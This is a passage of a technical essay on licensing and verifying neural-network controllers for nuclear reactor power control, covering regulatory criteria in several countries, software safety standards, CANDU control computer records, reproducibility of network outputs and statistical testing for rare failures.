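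Criterion 25 of the General Design Criteria requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its design limits after any single malfunction of the equipment that controls reactivity, such as accidental withdrawal of control rods. Engineers usually analyse this by assuming that a group of rods withdraws at the highest speed the machinery allows. The analysis is the same whether a broken relay or an error in the network caused the withdrawal. A network that can only move the rods, through the existing machinery, may therefore cause nothing worse than the analysis already covers. Each pump or valve that the network also controls weakens that argument.

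Criterion 24 requires designers to separate the protection system from the control systems, so that a failure in control leaves protection intact. Under Criterion 12, the design must either rule out power oscillations that could push the fuel past its limits or allow the plant to detect and suppress them reliably. A learned controller that tracked total power perfectly while a xenon oscillation grew would not help meet this criterion.

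Some of these requirements may loosen. The July proposal would allow departures from the General Design Criteria without an exemption. It would also drop the specific duty in Criterion 28 to analyse the sudden ejection or dropping of a control rod, and applicants could propose another accident for testing the limits on reactivity. The NRC also drafted guidance with set thresholds for sorting events into categories, which would determine how thoroughly an owner has to analyse each event. Decades of records can help to sort mechanical faults, but there are no records of a network's mistakes in commercial operation, so sorting those would depend heavily on the applicant's estimate.

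The proposal would also let owners change the computer modelling methods in their safety analysis without NRC review if they ran an acceptable programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. They would have to check that the software solves its equations correctly, compare its results with reality, and work out how wrong it could be. This would apply to a learned model that predicts, say, fuel temperature for the safety report, but not directly to a learned controller, which acts on the plant instead of analysing it. An owner would still be wise to put the simulator used to test the controller through the same checks.

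### What regulators have written about AI

The NRC's web pages on AI now call it "SI", for super intelligence. An executive order of 29 September 2026 introduced the term, and NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that it refers to the same technologies the agency used to call AI. The new name doesn't imply that the systems have become more capable.

In its 2023 AI strategic plan, the NRC set out a scale of autonomy for nuclear uses of AI. The power-control examples in the table are illustrations and don't come from the plan.

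| Level | Who decides | Example in power control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI involved | A PID loop moves the rods |
| 1, insight | A person, with AI help that does not affect safety or control | A network forecasts next week's demand for planners |
| 2, collaboration | A person, who checks and carries out the AI's recommendation | A network suggests a boron dilution and the operator makes it |
| 3, operation | The AI, under human supervision | A network moves the rods while the operator watches |
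| 4, fully autonomous | The AI, without human intervention or oversight | A network runs an unstaffed reactor |

The NRC expects to look harder at systems higher on the scale. This is sensible as a rough guide, but the scale measures only human involvement. An operator who gets forty good suggestions a day from a Level 2 system will learn to accept the next one without much thought. A Level 3 system that can move one rod group by a few steps may be able to do far less damage. The scale also has no obvious place for the arrangement Beja-Battais and colleagues used, in which a network makes suggestions to a predictive controller and another program, rather than a human, checks each suggestion against a stated limit.

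Next, the NRC had a contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, examine whether its existing rules were adequate for AI. The review began in June 2023 and ended with a report in October 2024. It covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 of its regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. The NRC says the review found the framework "generally sufficient" for AI, though clarification or more guidance may help in some areas. Section 50.54, for example, clearly covers an unlicensed person who moves a rod, but a learned controller would need it to clarify how much an operator has to understand before consenting to a machine's choices.

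Little of the NRC's published AI research is about controlling reactors. The agency's examples are using machine learning to plan inspections, recognising cybersecurity states and analysing regulatory documents. In a joint project with the French and German nuclear safety bodies ASNR and GRS, it is developing a framework for using and evaluating language-processing software in nuclear oversight, and the US contribution centres on operating experience such as event reports. These are sensible places for a regulator to start, because a poor summary of an event report won't damage fuel, but they do little to prepare the NRC for an application to let a network move control rods. The NRC did discuss "regulatory and technical considerations" for the industry's own use of AI at a public workshop in September 2026.

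In September 2024, the Canadian, British and US regulators published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to consider both how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. This is better than considering autonomy alone, because it distinguishes a network that makes small adjustments to one rod group from one that runs the whole plant. The developer of a learned controller should therefore first work out what the worst command could do, and only then decide how closely a person has to supervise. The paper gives no error limit or number of tests that would satisfy all three regulators.

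### Outside the United States

British law requires a nuclear plant's owner to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and leaves the owner to show how the plant meets that goal. The owner must defend the design in a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough. Conditions in the site licence also limit work that may affect safety to suitably qualified and experienced people, and require the owner to control any modification according to its importance for safety.

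Under this system the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British regulator, can consider a learned controller without any new law. But besides meeting a limit, an owner needs a good reason for not using a simpler controller if it would do the job with less risk at reasonable cost. Some learned controllers are hard to justify on these grounds. For example, the predictive controller that Beja-Battais and colleagues used as their expert was already fast enough for its task, so speed alone would be a weak reason to replace it with a network.

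The British regulator has also run a trial with the Environment Agency in which specialists worked through how they would assess two possible uses of AI, one concerning a plant's structural integrity and the other robots in confined spaces. Neither use involved changing reactor power, but the exercise could still help the developer of a controller, because the hardest part of a British application is likely to be agreeing on what the safety case must contain.

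The IAEA's safety standards bind most countries only if they adopt them, as many do. Its standard on nuclear power plant design, revised in 2016, requires reliable control systems that keep the plant's main quantities within their operating ranges. It also calls for suitable development and testing of any computer equipment on which an important system depends, and for measures to stop control systems from interfering with protection systems. All of these requirements apply to a learned controller. The standard leaves national regulators to decide how reliable the controller must be and how many tests are needed to show it.

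The European Union's AI Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including safety components in the supply of electricity. Developers of these systems must manage risks, provide for human oversight, and achieve and declare a suitable level of accuracy. But the Act's introductory text describes such safety components as systems that protect people or infrastructure and are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. On that reading, the strict duties might not apply to a learned controller, because a plant can hardly function without its power control system. They would still apply to a learned safety filter that checks the controller's commands. Even for the systems it covers, the Act sets no specific accuracy figure.

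### Whether the existing rules are enough

The NRC's view that its framework is generally sufficient has considerable merit. Criterion 10 protects the fuel whether a person, a PID loop or a neural network is in control, and section 50.59 applies to a change that makes shutdowns more frequent, regardless of how the new equipment works. Rules like these remain useful as technology changes, whereas a rule written around the neural networks of 2023 would already need revision. It would also need a definition of AI, which might include some predictive controllers that raise no concern and exclude a learned controller that deserves attention.

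The NRC can refuse or restrict a learned controller today, and an owner who installed one that pushed fuel past its limits would be breaking existing law. Critics say that the US has no rule specific to AI, so developers don't know what they have to prove. This criticism seems mistaken if it means that the NRC lacks authority.

The complaint is much stronger when it is about evidence. A company developing a new model of the boiling crisis knows it has to meet the 95/95 criterion and can plan its experiments accordingly, but a company developing a learned controller has no such target. It could run 59 simulations or 50,000 and still not know whether the NRC would accept the result or want some other kind of evidence. A good developer may therefore do far more work than necessary or give up on the idea. The uncertainty also puts pressure on the reviewer, who has to judge a new technology on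 a deadline without a standard to point to.

The NRC could fill this gap without a new law by publishing a regulatory guide for learned controllers, as it has done for shutdown settings. The guide would give an acceptable failure rate and the conditions that tests have to cover. Applicants could still propose something else, since regulatory guides aren't binding. Choosing the failure rate would be difficult, though, and the 95% standard the agency knows best would allow far too many breaches in routine operation.

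## What conventional control software must show, and where a trained network differs

Regulators have no agreed failure rate for learned controllers, but they do have detailed standards for software, which mostly govern how engineers specify, build and check a program. Tests of the finished program can't settle whether it is safe, according to the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the common position of eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries. A sensor that reads correctly at 40% and 60% of its range will almost certainly read correctly at 50%, but a program can contain an instruction that runs only when the input is at 50%. The task force therefore also wants evidence about the development process and the competence of the people who carried it out.

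The 2026 edition applies these positions unchanged to AI, including machine learning. It defines software broadly enough to include all the data that determine a calculation, so a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are software. The code that multiplies them is only a small part of what an owner has to justify.

### How the standards grade software

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in its standard IEC 61226, sorts plant functions into three categories by their importance to safety. The category determines which software standard applies. The examples below are typical, though a particular plant may differ.

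| Category | Typical example | Software standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | The protection system that drops the rods | IEC 60880 |
| B | Power control, where nothing else keeps the plant within its analysed range | IEC 62138, stricter part |
| C | Power control, where other equipment also does so | IEC 62138, lighter part |
| None | A program that forecasts electricity demand for planners | No nuclear software standard |

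IEC (2018), the second edition of IEC 62138, covers only what is specific to software and leaves the rest to IEC 61513, which covers the whole system, including hardware. The rules have been stable for some time, and IEC (2026), a new standard on qualifying control equipment, still takes its software requirements from the 2006 edition of IEC 60880 and the 2018 edition of IEC 62138.

US practice mostly divides equipment into safety-related and non-safety-related. The main industry standard for digital safety systems is IEEE 7-4.3.2, which the NRC endorses in Regulatory Guide 1.152. Guides 1.168 to 1.173 cover verification, configuration management, testing and written requirements for the same systems. Power control in most US plants isn't safety-related, so these guides don't apply to it directly. The IAEA's *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) covers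 both control and protection systems, and recommends more independent checking for the higher safety classes.

The class depends on what the equipment does, not on the technology inside it. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI in a plant's control equipment has to meet the existing requirements for such equipment, which vary with its function and safety class. (At the time, plants used AI only in applications that weren't safety-related.) A network that replaces a PID loop in category C therefore starts in category C. But if it also takes over boron control, its failures could have consequences that the loop's failures never had, and the owner would have to classify it again.

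One way to reduce the risk is to prevent the network from moving the control rods directly. In *Can We Use Machine Learning to Control Nuclear Power Plants?*, an Idaho National Laboratory presentation, Farber (2023) proposes that a conventional controller handle the equipment while machine learning supports it in a supervisory role. This doesn't automatically lower the network's class. Under the task force's rules, software that supplies data to a control system needs at least the same class as that system, unless a different method independently checks the data or the owner shows that the supplying software can't corrupt the system. A network that sends a PID loop a new target every minute would therefore need at least the loop's class unless one of these exceptions applied.

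### What a lower class still requires

An owner has to produce less evidence for a lower class. In the task force's example for newly written software, a safety system needs requirements that reviewers can trace through development, plus a separate independent assessment. A safety-related system (category B or C) needs neither. It still needs unambiguous specifications, validated tools, a verification plan, validation by independent people and an analysis of common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent pieces of equipment.

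The owner has to justify every relaxation and, at a minimum, work out what happens when the software fails. A relaxation is easier to defend if other equipment would detect the failure and correct its effects in time. This is a good reason to put a safety filter, a separate check on each command, after a learned controller. The filter provides some of the assurance that the network's documentation can't.

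For power control, the most important requirement is that no failure should cause an accident that the plant's safety analysis does not cover. The usual analysis assumes that rods withdraw at the machinery's top speed, so it already covers a steady wrong command to the rods.

But a network could also fail in more complex ways, such as by alternating small rod withdrawals and insertions over a day, amplifying a xenon oscillation while total power stayed on target. An analysis that assumes the worst rod speed is of little use here, so the owner would also have to show that an alarm or an operating limit would catch the oscillation in time.

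### The record of Canada's control computers

Computers have regulated reactor power in Canada for decades, and a trained network can be compared with their record. The CANDU, a Canadian reactor design that uses heavy water, has two control computers running identical programs. One controls the plant while the other stands by, and control passes to the standby when a check detects a fault. An article in the IAEA's bulletin gives the availability of this arrangement as 99.8%, which means it is unavailable for about 17 hours a year.

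*Review of the Reliability of Bruce 'B' RRS Dual Computer System* (Arsenault, Manship and Levan, 1995) examined the system's failures for the Canadian regulator. Between 1982 and 1994, the operators of 22 reactors reported 141 stalls, in which a computer stopped processing, and nearly all of them affected the plant. In 31 stalls both computers stopped, which should make the system cut reactor power automatically. Two separate shutdown systems back up that automatic cut. Some stalls still led to a loss of regulation, meaning that the computers no longer controlled the power.

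Software caused 7.5% of the stalls. Another 23.7% had no known cause, and software may have caused some of these too, because a program that runs late leaves no trace. The number of stalls fell from 28 in 1983 to one in 1994 as the systems matured.

One double stall has a clear software cause. On 7 December 1993, the control program at unit 1 of Ontario's Bruce A station received more interrupts than it could handle from a scanner that reads electrical contacts around the plant, and both computers stopped. (An interrupt makes a processor drop its current work and attend to something else.) Engineers later changed the software to handle up to 3,000 interrupts. The program had worked under ordinary conditions but failed in a rare burst of input, so hand-written software can have tail errors too.

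Arsenault and colleagues predicted about 1.1 double stalls a year across the 22 reactors, but the record shows 2.4. The gap looks like evidence of shared faults, yet most of it comes from a slip in the arithmetic. Their formula for the average time between double failures is

(3λ + μ) / (2λ²)

Here λ is the failure rate of one computer (0.0012 per hour) and μ is the repair rate (0.25 per hour, for a repair that takes four hours). The answer is about 88,000 hours, or ten years. They left the 2 out of the denominator and got twenty years. With the 2 restored, the formula predicts 2.2 double stalls a year, close to the record. This agreement doesn't show that the two computers fail independently, because the failure rates in the formula were rough estimates. The missing 2 does show how easily a calculated reliability can be wrong by a factor of two.

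Control can also fail because of equipment, even when the program is sound. *Simulations of Power Transients in a Loss of the Liquid-Zone-Control-System Pumps*, by Chow, Delorme and colleagues, describes a commissioning test at Wolsong 2, a CANDU reactor in South Korea. The testers cut the electrical supply to the system that adjusts power by changing water levels in compartments of the core. Valves closed slowly and reactor power rose by about 25%. No shutdown system acted, because the test was at low power.

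It would be unfair, then, to demand that a learned controller never fail, but the kind of failure matters as well as the number. A stalled computer stops resetting its watchdog, a timer that hands over control when it runs out. If a network computes a bad command on time, its computer still resets the timer, and a standby computer running the same network on the same readings computes the same bad command. Conventional programs can also compute bad commands, but the Canadian reports are mostly about computers that stopped, which is easier to detect.

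### The demands one by one

The table assumes a frozen network, meaning one that no longer learns, in a power control system.

| Demand | Can a trained network meet it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements traced to code | By other means | Engineers trace each requirement to training data, tests and outside limits |
| Fixed execution time | As written | An ordinary network does the same arithmetic every time |
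| Reviewable logic | Not at all, unless the network is tiny | Nobody can read a rule off thousands of weights |
| Test coverage | By other means | Tests have to cover plant conditions, since covering the code is trivial |
| Configuration control | As written | A network that keeps learning in service can't meet it at all |
| Independent verification | As written | The checkers ideally use a simulator of their own |
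| Defence against common-cause failure | By other means | A conventional controller or filter backs up the network |
| Failures within the analysed accidents | As written, if the machinery limits every command | Wider control makes this harder to show |

**Written requirements.** An engineer can write a requirement such as "keep the axial offset within 5 points of its reference" as easily for a network as for a conventional program. A reviewer can then look for the lines of the conventional program that carry it out, but a network has no such lines because nearly every weight contributes a little to every command. Developers can instead link each requirement to the training examples that teach it, the tests that check it and any outside limit that enforces it. That may be enough for power control, where regulators can relax full tracing of requirements to code.

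Owners of hand-written software haven't always met this demand either. *Review of Bruce A reactor regulating system software* (1995) found that nobody had ever clearly documented what the software regulating the station's four reactors should do, and that the design documents were incomplete and inaccurate. The owner, Ontario Hydro, relied on its technical staff to know the code well enough to change it correctly. The owner of a network can't rely on staff in this way, because none of them will ever know what each weight is for.

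**Execution time.** A feedforward network's execution time is easy to predict because it does the same number of calculations for every decision, whatever the plant is doing. A network with 20 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output needs 20 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 = 5,440 multiplications per decision, which take about 54 microseconds at a hundred million multiplications a second. Model predictive control is harder to time because its search for the best commands can take longer in difficult conditions. A language model that writes its commands as text takes longer when it writes more, so its designers would have to cap the length.

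The computers at Bruce B, the neighbouring station, had much less spare processing time. The owner estimated that the control programs used about 85% of the processor's capacity, and Arsenault and colleagues recommended no more than 50 to 60%. An overloaded computer might be too late to reduce the reactor's power partway, in which case a shutdown system would act first. The reactor might then stay off for eight hours, whereas a timely partial reduction would have allowed a restart in half an hour.

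**Reviewable logic.** Farber lists simplicity and explainability among the qualities that regulators consider, along with determinism and verifiability. Conventional control isn't always simple. Koclas's course notes, *Reactor Control and Simulation*, describe the logic of the CANDU program that calculates the power error as very complicated and very difficult to explain exactly, and then give a much simplified version.

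Still, people can find faults in such a program by reading it. Arsenault and colleagues worked from design documents and noticed a flaw in the Bruce B routine that drops four absorber rods when a measurement passes its limit. While the rods fall, the routine checks only the reactor power and the measurement that triggered the drop. If that measurement recovers, the routine stops the rods, even if another measurement has since passed its limit. They couldn't clearly match this fault to any of the 141 reports. A test would have revealed it only if someone had thought to make two measurements pass their limits in the right order.

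Nobody could find the equivalent flaw by reading a network's weights. Formal analysis can prove some properties of a network, but someone has to think of each property first.

**Test coverage.** Testers of conventional software often count how many of a program's branches their tests have exercised. This count is nearly useless for a network, because a single test can run every line of the code. The closest thing to a branch is a unit that switches on or off depending on its input. A network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰, and no test programme could cover more than a tiny share of them. Testers have to cover plant conditions instead, such as power level, fuel age and xenon history, and use statistics to judge how the network might behave in untested conditions.

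One advantage of networks over branching programs is that most of the common kinds are continuous, so a small enough change in a reading causes only a small change in the command, as in an analogue instrument. This makes it more reasonable to infer how a network behaves between two test points, provided its response isn't too steep there.

**Configuration control.** Engineers have to know exactly which version of everything is running. The IAEA guide extends this to the tools that produce or check the software, and to the settings used with them. It also recommends that staff be able to identify the installed software from the equipment itself. For a network, the list would include the weights, the constants that scale each reading, the training data, the training program, and the version of the simulator. Recording all this is not difficult, but a research group that trains networks every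 day may not be in the habit of doing it.

**Independent verification.** Under the same guide, the people who check a system should be competent, set their own scope and face no budget or schedule pressure from the developers. A network can be checked under these conditions, but the team also needs plant data or a different simulator from the one used in training. If xenon builds up too slowly in the training simulator, tests on that simulator can show good performance without revealing the error.

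**Common-cause failure.** Two copies of one network protect against a broken circuit board but not against a bad rule, just as two copies of the Bruce A program did not. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write different programs for the same job. The task force warns that such programs may still fail together, because every team finds the same parts of the problem hard. Two networks trained on the same data seem even more prone to this, since both are likely to be weak in conditions the data leave out. A network is better paired with a simple conventional controller than with a second network.

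### Getting the same command every time

Once engineers freeze its weights, a network is a fixed function that turns readings into a command through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its behaviour should therefore be reproducible, but developers can lose this property in several ways, most of them avoidable.

Some controllers choose commands at random by design, as Lee and colleagues' language model does, and reinforcement learning often trains a network to try actions at random. Developers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable option. Until they do, testing a situation once shows very little, because a single test has a 99.5% chance of missing a bad command that the model picks one time in 200.

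Switching off the randomness may still not make the output reproducible, because computers round their numbers. Many AI systems use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can represent 1.0 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. Suppose a computer has to add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first, it rounds the result down to 1.0, and does the same after adding 0.0027, so the order of addition changes the answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and shows that the more precise 32-bit format returns the same answer in both orders.

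The order of addition matters because processors working in parallel split long sums into pieces, and the split depends on the hardware and the workload. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models with random sampling switched off in twelve arrangements, using two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). On one set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of one model in 16-bit arithmetic had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the arrangements. In 32-bit arithmetic the variation on those problems disappeared, though small differences remained on other tests.

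Such tiny errors can have large effects because a language model must choose a single word at each step. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability about six percentage points higher than "have" in one arrangement, while in another "have" led by a hundredth of a point. All the text after such a switch can differ. If the text is a rod command, a switch could change a digit of the rod position. A network that outputs a number directly is much less affected, because a rounding error in the last decimal place moves the rods by an amount too small to measure.

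Online services are affected most because their batch size changes with the number of users. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies this change in batch size as the main reason the same request gets different answers, on ordinary processors as well as graphics chips. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise treats batch size as the source of variation when a model runs on a single graphics chip. A reactor controller can avoid the problem by running on its own computer and handling one request at a time, but sending the plant's readings to a shared server would bring it back.

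New hardware is harder to avoid over a plant's life of several decades. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists different chip models, driver versions and library updates among the changes that can alter a network's arithmetic. It also describes routines that make the results identical to the last bit but run more slowly. For a network with a few thousand weights, the slowdown would hardly matter. Engineers could also convert the network to whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition does not affect the result as long as the totals do not overflow.

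Whichever method they choose, they should keep a file of recorded inputs and commands, replay it after every replacement, and compare the results. They shouldn't rely on the paperwork to find out when a replacement has happened. The Bruce B hardware documents that Arsenault and colleagues reviewed did not mention the solid-state memory that had replaced a disk.

Retraining changes a network far more than rounding does. When engineers correct a conventional program, they can often show that the change affects only one routine. Retraining can shift every weight, so a network that improves at low power may get worse at full power. Even with the same data, a second training run usually produces a different network, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order.

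This also affects how much credit an owner can claim for past operation. For existing software, the task force accepts operating experience with another version only if an analysis shows that later changes did not alter the relevant parts. An owner could rarely show that for a retrained network, so ten years of good operation with the old network would be weak evidence for the new one.

A reactor's response changes as its fuel ages, which creates pressure to retrain the network. It would be better to train one network on the whole life of the fuel, with the fuel's age as an input, and not retrain it. A controller that keeps learning during operation has no fixed version to test or approve.

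### Repeatable does not mean predictable

Suppose testers try a frozen network at every whole percentage of power from 50 to 100, and it behaves well each time. At 73.4% power, with old fuel and falling xenon, it withdraws the rods when it should insert them. It does so every time the plant reaches that condition, and would do the same on the standby computer, so its behaviour is repeatable even though nobody predicted it.

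Now suppose another controller adds a random adjustment to each command that changes power by at most 0.1%. It almost never gives the same command twice, but an operator can predict roughly what it will do. It would be a safer choice for a regulator than the first controller.

Repeatability still helps engineers investigate faults. After an odd command, they can feed the recorded readings back into the network, reproduce the command, and vary one reading at a time to find what caused it. They can then check whether a correction has worked. With a controller that samples at random, they might repeat the conditions fifty times without seeing the fault.

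Running a network again on identical inputs is less helpful for predicting its future behaviour, because readings always contain some noise and a plant hardly ever presents exactly the same inputs twice. The two Bruce B computers ran the same program but didn't run in step, and one could respond up to half a second after the other. Engineers need to know how far a network's command can move when a temperature reading shifts by half a degree, which a repeat run won't show.

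## How many tests show that large errors are rare

Nobody can find a network's rare mistakes by reading its weights, so an owner has to run the controller many times and count the failures, meaning tests in which the controller breaks a stated limit. The rarer the owner claims failures to be, the more tests the owner needs to support the claim.

### The number of clean tests

The reasoning behind the 59-run rule works for any failure rate *p*, not only 5%. A controller that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the number of clean tests needed to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below *p*:

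*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

A claim of at most one failure in a thousand needs 2,995 tests without a failure, and a claim of at most one in ten thousand needs 29,956. For a small failure rate *p*, the number of tests needed is very close to 3/*p*, so claiming a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

The table converts these rates into failures a year for a controller that makes 50 adjustments a day, or 18,250 a year.

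| Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Clean tests needed | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 910 |
| 0.15% | 1,996 | about 27 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 18 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 2 |
| 1 in 182,500 | about 547,000 | 0.1 |

The last column shows how often failures could still occur, not how often they are expected to. A controller that passes 1,996 tests may never fail. But its owner still couldn't rule out a failure every two weeks.

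Good controllers can also fail the test. A controller that fails once in 10,000 adjustments has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a claim of one in a thousand, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests.

### What a single failure costs

An owner can plan to allow one failure in the *n* tests. The chance of at most one failure, (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, must then be 5% or less. For a claim of one in a thousand, that takes about 4,740 tests, compared with 2,995 if no failures are allowed.

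The owner has to choose this plan before testing starts. An owner who plans for no failures, sees one, and then runs the extra 1,750 or so tests gives the controller two chances to pass. This raises the probability of accepting a controller that fails once in a thousand tests from 5% to about 7.6%.

In practice, a failure usually requires more extra tests than that, because engineers want to correct its cause. The British guidance *Computer Based Safety Systems* (ONR, 2023) requires them to correct any failure and test the revised version. Correcting a network usually means retraining it, so the count of tests without a failure goes back to zero.

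Ordinary programs have a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that correcting a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the correction can make the program. They also give data from a command and control system whose developers corrected faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that caused frequent failures had appeared early, and the remaining ones took longer and longer to find.

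### How the assumptions fail in a reactor

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real operation, that somebody judges every result correctly, and that the controller does not change. All of these conditions are difficult to meet for a reactor.

Sixty simulated days with 50 adjustments each give 3,000 results. If failures on the same day are linked, these may be too few to show that large errors occur in no more than one adjustment in a thousand. A drifting temperature sensor can give the controller wrong readings all day, and xenon carries the effects of one adjustment into the next. If failures tend to fill whole days, the 3,000 results provide little more evidence than 60 independent tests. If the simulator always supplies perfect readings, the tests provide no evidence about sensor drift.

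A controller might never fail in the first nine-tenths of the fuel's life, then fail once in a hundred adjustments in the last tenth. Its average failure rate would be one in a thousand, but that would not reassure operators who saw a failure every other day in the weeks before refuelling. Engineers would have a 95% chance of catching the problem with 2,995 tests spread evenly over the fuel's life, and no chance if they tested only on fresh fuel. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on old fuel is below one in a thousand, the owner needs 2,995 tests on old fuel, all without a failure.

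If the plant's grid loses a major transmission line once a year, that event accounts for one adjustment in 18,250. A controller that fails every time a line is lost still has an 85% chance of passing 2,995 tests drawn in proportion to normal operation. The pass would be correct, since the overall failure rate is below one in a thousand, but the controller would still fail the next time a line was lost.

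Engineers can run extra tests of such events and then weight the results by how often each event occurs. But they need to know those frequencies, which change as a grid adds wind and solar power. Research at Bristol University, described in REF 2021, the UK's national research assessment, showed how to design statistical tests that also meet coverage targets. For a learned controller, the tests would need to cover plant conditions.

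Failures are easier to detect in a power controller than in many programs, because a computer can compare the axial offset and other quantities with their limits at every moment of a run. The check must still cover the right quantities for long enough. A check of only the final power will pass a run in which the axial offset left its band on the way, and a one-hour run can't reveal a xenon oscillation with a period of 15 hours. If the check misses half of all failures at random, 2,995 clean results support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.2%. If it always misses one kind of failure, the tests provide no evidence about that kind.

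An owner who retrains the network at every refuelling needs a full new set of tests each time, and running that many may be practical only in simulation.

### Testing a controller that never stops

ONR's guide limits statistical testing to systems that respond to separate demands, such as protection systems. A power control system works continuously, so treating each adjustment as a separate demand is somewhat artificial. A failure rate per year suits it better.

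If failures occur at a steady rate λ, the chance of none in a time *T* is e^(−λ*T*), and 95% confidence requires *T* to be about 3/λ. Showing that a controller fails less than once in ten years therefore takes 30 years of clean running. That is a realistic target: 0.1 dangerous failures a year is ONR's initial figure for a continuously operating system in its lowest safety class. (A controller can break a tolerance band without causing a dangerous failure, so an owner might set separate targets for the two.)

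A simulator can run faster than the plant. One that covers 48 hours of operation in six minutes would cover 30 years in about 23 days.

The best-known pessimistic result comes from two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993). *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers aircraft systems that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

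Testing still takes too long even if programmers correct the faults it finds. Butler and Finelli extrapolated how the reliability of six experimental programs improved as programmers removed bugs. For one program, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

They also calculated that slower systems need less testing time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one that handles a single input a day needs about 16 months. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to run and that judging the results also takes time. One failure in ten years is about one in 90,000 hours, which is within what they call moderate reliability. A reactor's power controller with a separate protection system behind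 it doesn't need the very low failure rates that make aircraft software so hard to test.

Littlewood and Strigini's own result is less dramatic and more useful here. They treat probability as a strength of belief and ask what an observer with no earlier opinion should conclude from a clean record of length *t*₀. The chance of a further time *t* without failure comes out as

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 30 years without a failure, the observer should give a 50% chance to another 30 such years, and a 95% chance to only the next year and seven months. A good record with earlier products adds only limited confidence. If a team's method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the same kind of reasoning gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will succeed again. A team that had built eight good controllers would have a 90% chance of success with the ninth.

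### What the British regulator accepted at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in England, has a computerised primary protection system and a hard-wired secondary one. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report by an official study group, gives the reliability that the plant's safety case required. The primary system had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and the secondary system on no more than one in 10,000. If the two fail independently, they fail together on at most one demand in 10 million.

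The Sizewell B protection computers ran four identical copies of the software. *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports that common-mode failures, not random ones, limited the reliability the owner could claim.

In UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, a minister explained that the regulator wouldn't let the owner operate the software without an acceptable safety case. In 1991 the regulator judged that the best possible claim for such software was about one failure in 10,000 demands, and only if the software met every part of a rigorous special procedure. It considered one in 100,000 impractical to demonstrate with the techniques of the time.

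In the end the assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software was good enough to meet the one-in-1,000 figure the plant needed. They relied on the quality of its development, analysis of the finished program and dynamic testing, in which engineers run the equipment and check its responses. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes the test programme, which used a harness built by Rolls-Royce and Associates.

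Some experts argued for more tests, with real demands represented in their true proportions, because the results would have measured the failure rate directly. At 99% confidence, a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands needs about 4,600 tests without a failure. Each test took about five minutes, so the whole set would have run for 16 days, against 160 days for a claim of one in 10,000. Sixteen days seems short for a nuclear power station, and these experts appear to have had the better argument, although ONR warns that much of the effort goes into working out which demands to test and building the equipment to deliver them.

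ONR still treats one in 10,000 as the lowest failure probability that can be claimed for a single computerised safety system. It now highly recommends statistical testing to support, but not replace, evidence about how engineers built and checked the software. Slides by Kuball (2024) for the plant's owner, EDF Energy, likewise include random testing among the independent measures for building confidence.

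The 1998 report advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because their behaviour can be unpredictable and hard to validate. That advice may not apply to a learned power controller, which would usually belong to a lower safety class than Sizewell B's protection system. But the regulator accepted Sizewell B's figure largely on evidence from the design process and the code, and there is much less evidence of that kind for a neural network.

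### Later replies and conservative Bayesian methods

Computing is now so cheap that the number of tests is often no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), discussing their own earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that once testers can simulate huge numbers of demands, the larger doubts concern the test equipment and the method for deciding whether a test has failed. For a learned controller, a million failure-free runs on a simulator that models xenon slightly inaccurately may be less convincing than a few thousand on a better one.

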